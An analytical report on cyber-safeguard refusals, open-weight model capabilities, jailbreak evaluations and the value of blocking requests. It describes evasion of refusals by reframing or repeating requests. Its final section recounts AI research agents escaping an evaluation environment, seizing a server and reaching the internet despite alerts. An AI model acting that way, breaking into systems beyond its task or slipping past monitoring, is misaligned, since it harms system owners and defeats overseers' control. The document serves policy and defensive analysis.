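Reuters reported a fear that the refusals would drive American customers to Chinese models. One of these, GLM-5.2, had climbed the usage charts on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and the chief executive of the software company Snowflake had praised it. But Reuters also credited the model's low price and coding ability, and didn't report how many customers, if any, had left because of a refusal. Hugging Face and Andrew Ng's team switched models for particular security jobs, and neither reported giving up hosted models for other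 work.

Z.ai's share price is poor evidence too. Reuters noted that it had risen nearly ninefold since January. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) valued the company at $7 billion at its January listing and $65 billion on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. So investors had bid up the shares before most of them could have heard about the refusals.

American developers also faced the opposite pressure, to restrict their models. The Trump administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards. A month later, Sacks, a former official in the same administration, was complaining about such safeguards. A developer that loosened them to satisfy him might have ended up in another dispute with the administration like the one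 in June.

In August, after Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Z.ai argued that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It conceded that once it published the parameters, it couldn't control how people changed or used the model. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which competes with open-weight models, publicly warned about those with advanced cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

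### How willing the open-weight models are

Anthropic and OpenAI continue to restrict ordinary users' cyber work after they release a model. Z.ai's main restriction on GLM-5.3 was to delay its public release. It gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model, then released the parameters to everyone.

Open-weight models are trained to refuse some requests, but whether they refuse depends heavily on how the user presents the request. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The evaluators then dropped the malicious framing and gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working exploit over as many as 300 steps, and it never refused.

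This helps to reconcile CAISI's results with a harsher report. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks SaferAI gave it. An attacker can similarly avoid refusals by not stating a criminal purpose. The same point may also explain why Hugging Face mentioned no refusals from GLM-5.2, since the company's requests contained a lot of attack code but had no malicious purpose.

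Evaluators had little more trouble with other Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests, mainly for reverse engineering, but that repeating a request a few times was enough to get an answer. Incident responders do a lot of reverse engineering, so even these weak refusals partly affected defensive work.

All these tests used models with their trained refusals intact, but people who run a model themselves can remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on misuse. Rob T. Lee called removing refusals "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*.

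So the critics are right that an attacker whom Fable refuses can find another model willing to help, but their argument also depends on that model being about as good as Fable.

### How capable they are

In the summer of 2026, the open-weight models were clearly worse at attacking. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three American models on two benchmarks. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

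| Model | ExploitBench score | CTF-Archive puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI ran the American models without their external filters, so its comparison shows what attackers could gain if developers stopped blocking their requests. The press ranking that put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 doesn't hold for attacks.

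Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the most capable American models step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

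Averages can understate the risk, though. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and that rate may be enough for an attacker with many possible victims. The simulated network was weakly defended and unmonitored, so real networks would often be harder to attack.

Researchers also measure the gap in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

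The research group Epoch AI published a newer estimate on 16 October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the group's cyber index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter gap of four months for AI capabilities in general, but that estimate dates from May. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the cyber gap widened between July and October.

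*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on the length of the tasks that models can complete, gives a rough way to convert a lag in months into a difference in skill. It puts the doubling time of task length for recent models at 5.7 months, and the lag of GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, at the same amount. An attacker using the open-weight model would then be limited to tasks about half as long as those a frontier model can complete.

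More computing could offset some of the lag in open-weight models. When the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a larger budget, the length of task it could complete with 50% success rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. If open-weight models gain as much from extra attempts, a patient attacker could more than make up for a six-month lag. The attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

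An attacker may not need the best model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. If a victim just loaded a web page, the attacker could read their files and steal their saved passwords. The model worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users, so it didn't have to discover the flaws itself. A hosted model might have been able to do this half a year earlier, but that matters little to a criminal who can do it now.

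### The value of a head start

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws before comparable abilities spread to models without safeguards. This is probably the best argument for strict restrictions, because it doesn't require them to work forever.

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use that time. Fasano and colleagues report that its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software after Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview in April. By late September, the researchers concluded that comparable open-weight models had arrived, including GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits by itself. Glasswing's members had therefore had a head start of about five months on that ability.

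Finding a flaw protects people only after they install the fix. Experiments by Ament and colleagues show why this matters, because attackers can use every published fix to work out where the flaw is. A burst of 10,000 discoveries could leave organisations that update slowly more exposed for a time, though leaving the flaws for attackers to find would hardly have been better.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was more pessimistic about the lag. It interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as meaning that governments no longer believed they could keep powerful offensive AI away from malicious users. Even so, a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it. The breadth of the restrictions is harder to justify, because refusing to read a log doesn't preserve anyone's head start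 when open-weight models can already read it.

### What refusals and monitoring cost attackers

An attacker who stays with a safeguarded hosted model has to do extra work. Reuters noted that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting the attacks as defensive work. Fasano and colleagues' jailbreak tests suggest that attackers have to do much more of this work with Claude than with GLM-5.3.

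Nobody seems to have measured how many hours this extra work adds for real intruders, or how many attacks fail because of it. The effect is probably greatest for people without much skill, who can't tell a bad answer from a good one or finish a job that the model leaves incomplete. Attackers who can't afford the hardware for GLM-5.2 can rent it or buy access from a company that runs the model.

Weaker models may also be good enough for ordinary crime. Frank Teruel, chief operating officer of the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs, told Axios that hackers would likely spend the next few months making their existing operations cheaper and faster. That doesn't require new hacking techniques.

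Monitoring gives hosted models a clearer advantage. As AISI points out, a developer can watch for misuse, ban users and tighten its filters only while it controls access. It can also withdraw a model completely, as OpenAI did after the intrusion when it stopped all use of the research model by 25 July and restricted access to its parameters. Z.ai couldn't recall GLM-5.2 from everyone who had downloaded it.

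Cisco Talos writes that after developers banned state-sponsored actors from hosted models, the actors moved to models they ran themselves. It offers no example or data for this. If it is right, the bans pushed those attackers onto weaker models but also left developers unable to see what the attackers were doing.

### Which models attackers use

The best-documented attacks by outsiders involve hosted models. The 2025 espionage campaign GTG-1002 used Claude, and the intruder in OALABS Research's captured logs used both Claude and Codex. Forlini mentions a July report by the security company Sysdig on what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, but doesn't name the model used.

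These cases can't show what share of attackers use hosted models. Developers have records of activity on their own services, but someone running GLM-5.2 in a rented data centre leaves no record with Z.ai. Attacks that use hosted models are therefore much more likely to become public.

Some attackers in these cases used hosted models with safeguards when they could have downloaded a model without them, presumably because they thought the hosted models were better or easier to use. GTG-1002 is weaker evidence of what attackers would choose in late 2026, because open-weight models were further behind hosted ones in 2025.

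Attackers can also switch from one American hosted model to another, which people arguing over Chinese models tend to leave out. In OALABS Research's logs, the intruder still had Claude available when Codex refused. One developer's strictness protects less if the same cover story works on a competitor's model.

### When blocking is worth it

**Illustration 4** works through the argument with invented numbers. Suppose a filter flags a request, and let p be the probability that the sender is an attacker. Blocking an attacker prevents harm H, and blocking a defender loses benefit B, unless the person blocked has an equally good substitute, in which case blocking changes nothing. A share s of attackers and a share d of defenders have such a substitute.

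The expected harm averted is pH(1 − s). The expected benefit lost is (1 − p)B(1 − d). Blocking pays when the harm averted is larger, which rearranges to:

p > B(1 − d) / [B(1 − d) + H(1 − s)]

If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as a refused defender loses, then H = 100 and B = 1.

| Who has an equal substitute | s | d | Blocking pays when the chance of malice exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
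| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 90% of attackers, no defenders | 0.9 | 0 | 9% |
| No attackers, 90% of defenders | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 90% of both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1% |

Open-weight models don't by themselves make safeguards pointless. If attackers and defenders can switch to them equally easily, the threshold is the same as when neither can, although each block matters much less. The critics' argument is strongest when attackers can switch and defenders can't.

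Only about 1.9% of the requests that the filter in Illustration 1 blocked were malicious. That justifies blocking if the threshold is 1%, but not if it is 9%. If no defender has a substitute, the filter stops being worthwhile once about half of the attackers have one.

The improved version of that filter was correct about half the time, which would be accurate enough to justify blocking in every row of the table. A developer that can improve its filter this much doesn't need a precise estimate of how many attackers have switched to Chinese models.

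The values also depend on the task. In July 2026, few attackers could have found an open-weight model as good as the best hosted models at writing a difficult browser exploit, so s was low for that task. For explaining a captured payload, s is close to 1, because the attacker who wrote the payload already knows what it does. A small clinic trying to understand the same payload may have no substitute for the hosted model. A safeguard that blocks both requests therefore blocks the clinic in the row where blocking is hardest to justify.

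Among other simplifications, the formula treats a substitute as either equal or useless. In practice, an attacker who switches to GLM-5.2 gets a weaker tool, and a defender who switches loses hours. Restrictions therefore reduce both the harm and the benefit even when people switch.

The formula also uses averages. State agencies and skilled criminals can do the most damage and are the most likely to have a substitute for the blocked model. Hospitals and schools may lose the most from a refusal and are among the least likely to have a substitute. For both reasons, the formula overstates the value of blocking. But a strong model may also turn an unskilled person into a dangerous attacker, and a refusal is most likely to stop that kind of attacker.

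Letting a request through doesn't always result in the full H, either, because the developer may recognise a pattern in the attacker's later requests and close the account. If a blocked attacker moves to a private machine, the developer can't see those later requests.

Finally, a new open-weight model can raise both s and d within a day, and a law can lower them. If the US restricted downloads of Chinese models, law-abiding companies would lose a fallback, while attackers could keep the copies they already had. This would lower d more than s and move the country towards the 9% row, unless American open-weight models replaced the Chinese ones. A rule that stopped developers from publishing the next generation of models could work better, because nobody would have a copy yet, but the US can't easily impose it on Chinese developers.

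### The safeguards missing from the attack

OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the Hugging Face intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its public products. The attacking agents didn't run on an open-weight model, and no outsider had jailbroken a hosted one.

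On 20 July, Delangue spoke of attackers who ignore guardrails. The next day, OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible for the attack. Those models had almost no guardrails. The case is therefore weak evidence of what criminals can get hold of, but good evidence of how large H could be, because OpenAI's models did in days, on real systems, the kind of work that safeguards on hosted models are meant to prevent.

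OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe, and gives three kinds of evidence from tests it ran afterwards.

OpenAI found in evaluations that the classifiers guarding its products would have flagged high-risk answers from ExploitGym. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the classifiers would have detected the agents leaving the test environment. ExploitGym's tasks involve writing exploits, so the classifiers would have flagged the work either way. They might well have prevented the intrusion by making the test impossible to run.

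OpenAI also repeated the tests with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, in experiments it calls preliminary. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Even so, one success could have been enough, because OpenAI ran many agents and they shared their discoveries on a message board.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which another model checks risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Auto-review either blocks a risky action or requires the user to confirm it. This protects a well-meaning user from an agent that goes too far, but a user who wanted the break-in could approve the action whenever prompted.

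So OpenAI's tests support its claim fairly well for an accident like this one, but much less well for a deliberate attack by a customer. OpenAI also ran all of the tests itself, with the advantage of knowing what had happened.

Someone also has to act on what monitoring detects. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents scanning its research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff traced the activity to the agents' message board and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. This differs somewhat from production, where a classifier could have blocked the agents without waiting for that decision. Another alert on 5 July led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the Artifactory server. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on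 7 July. Agents reached the public internet through Artifactory again the next day.
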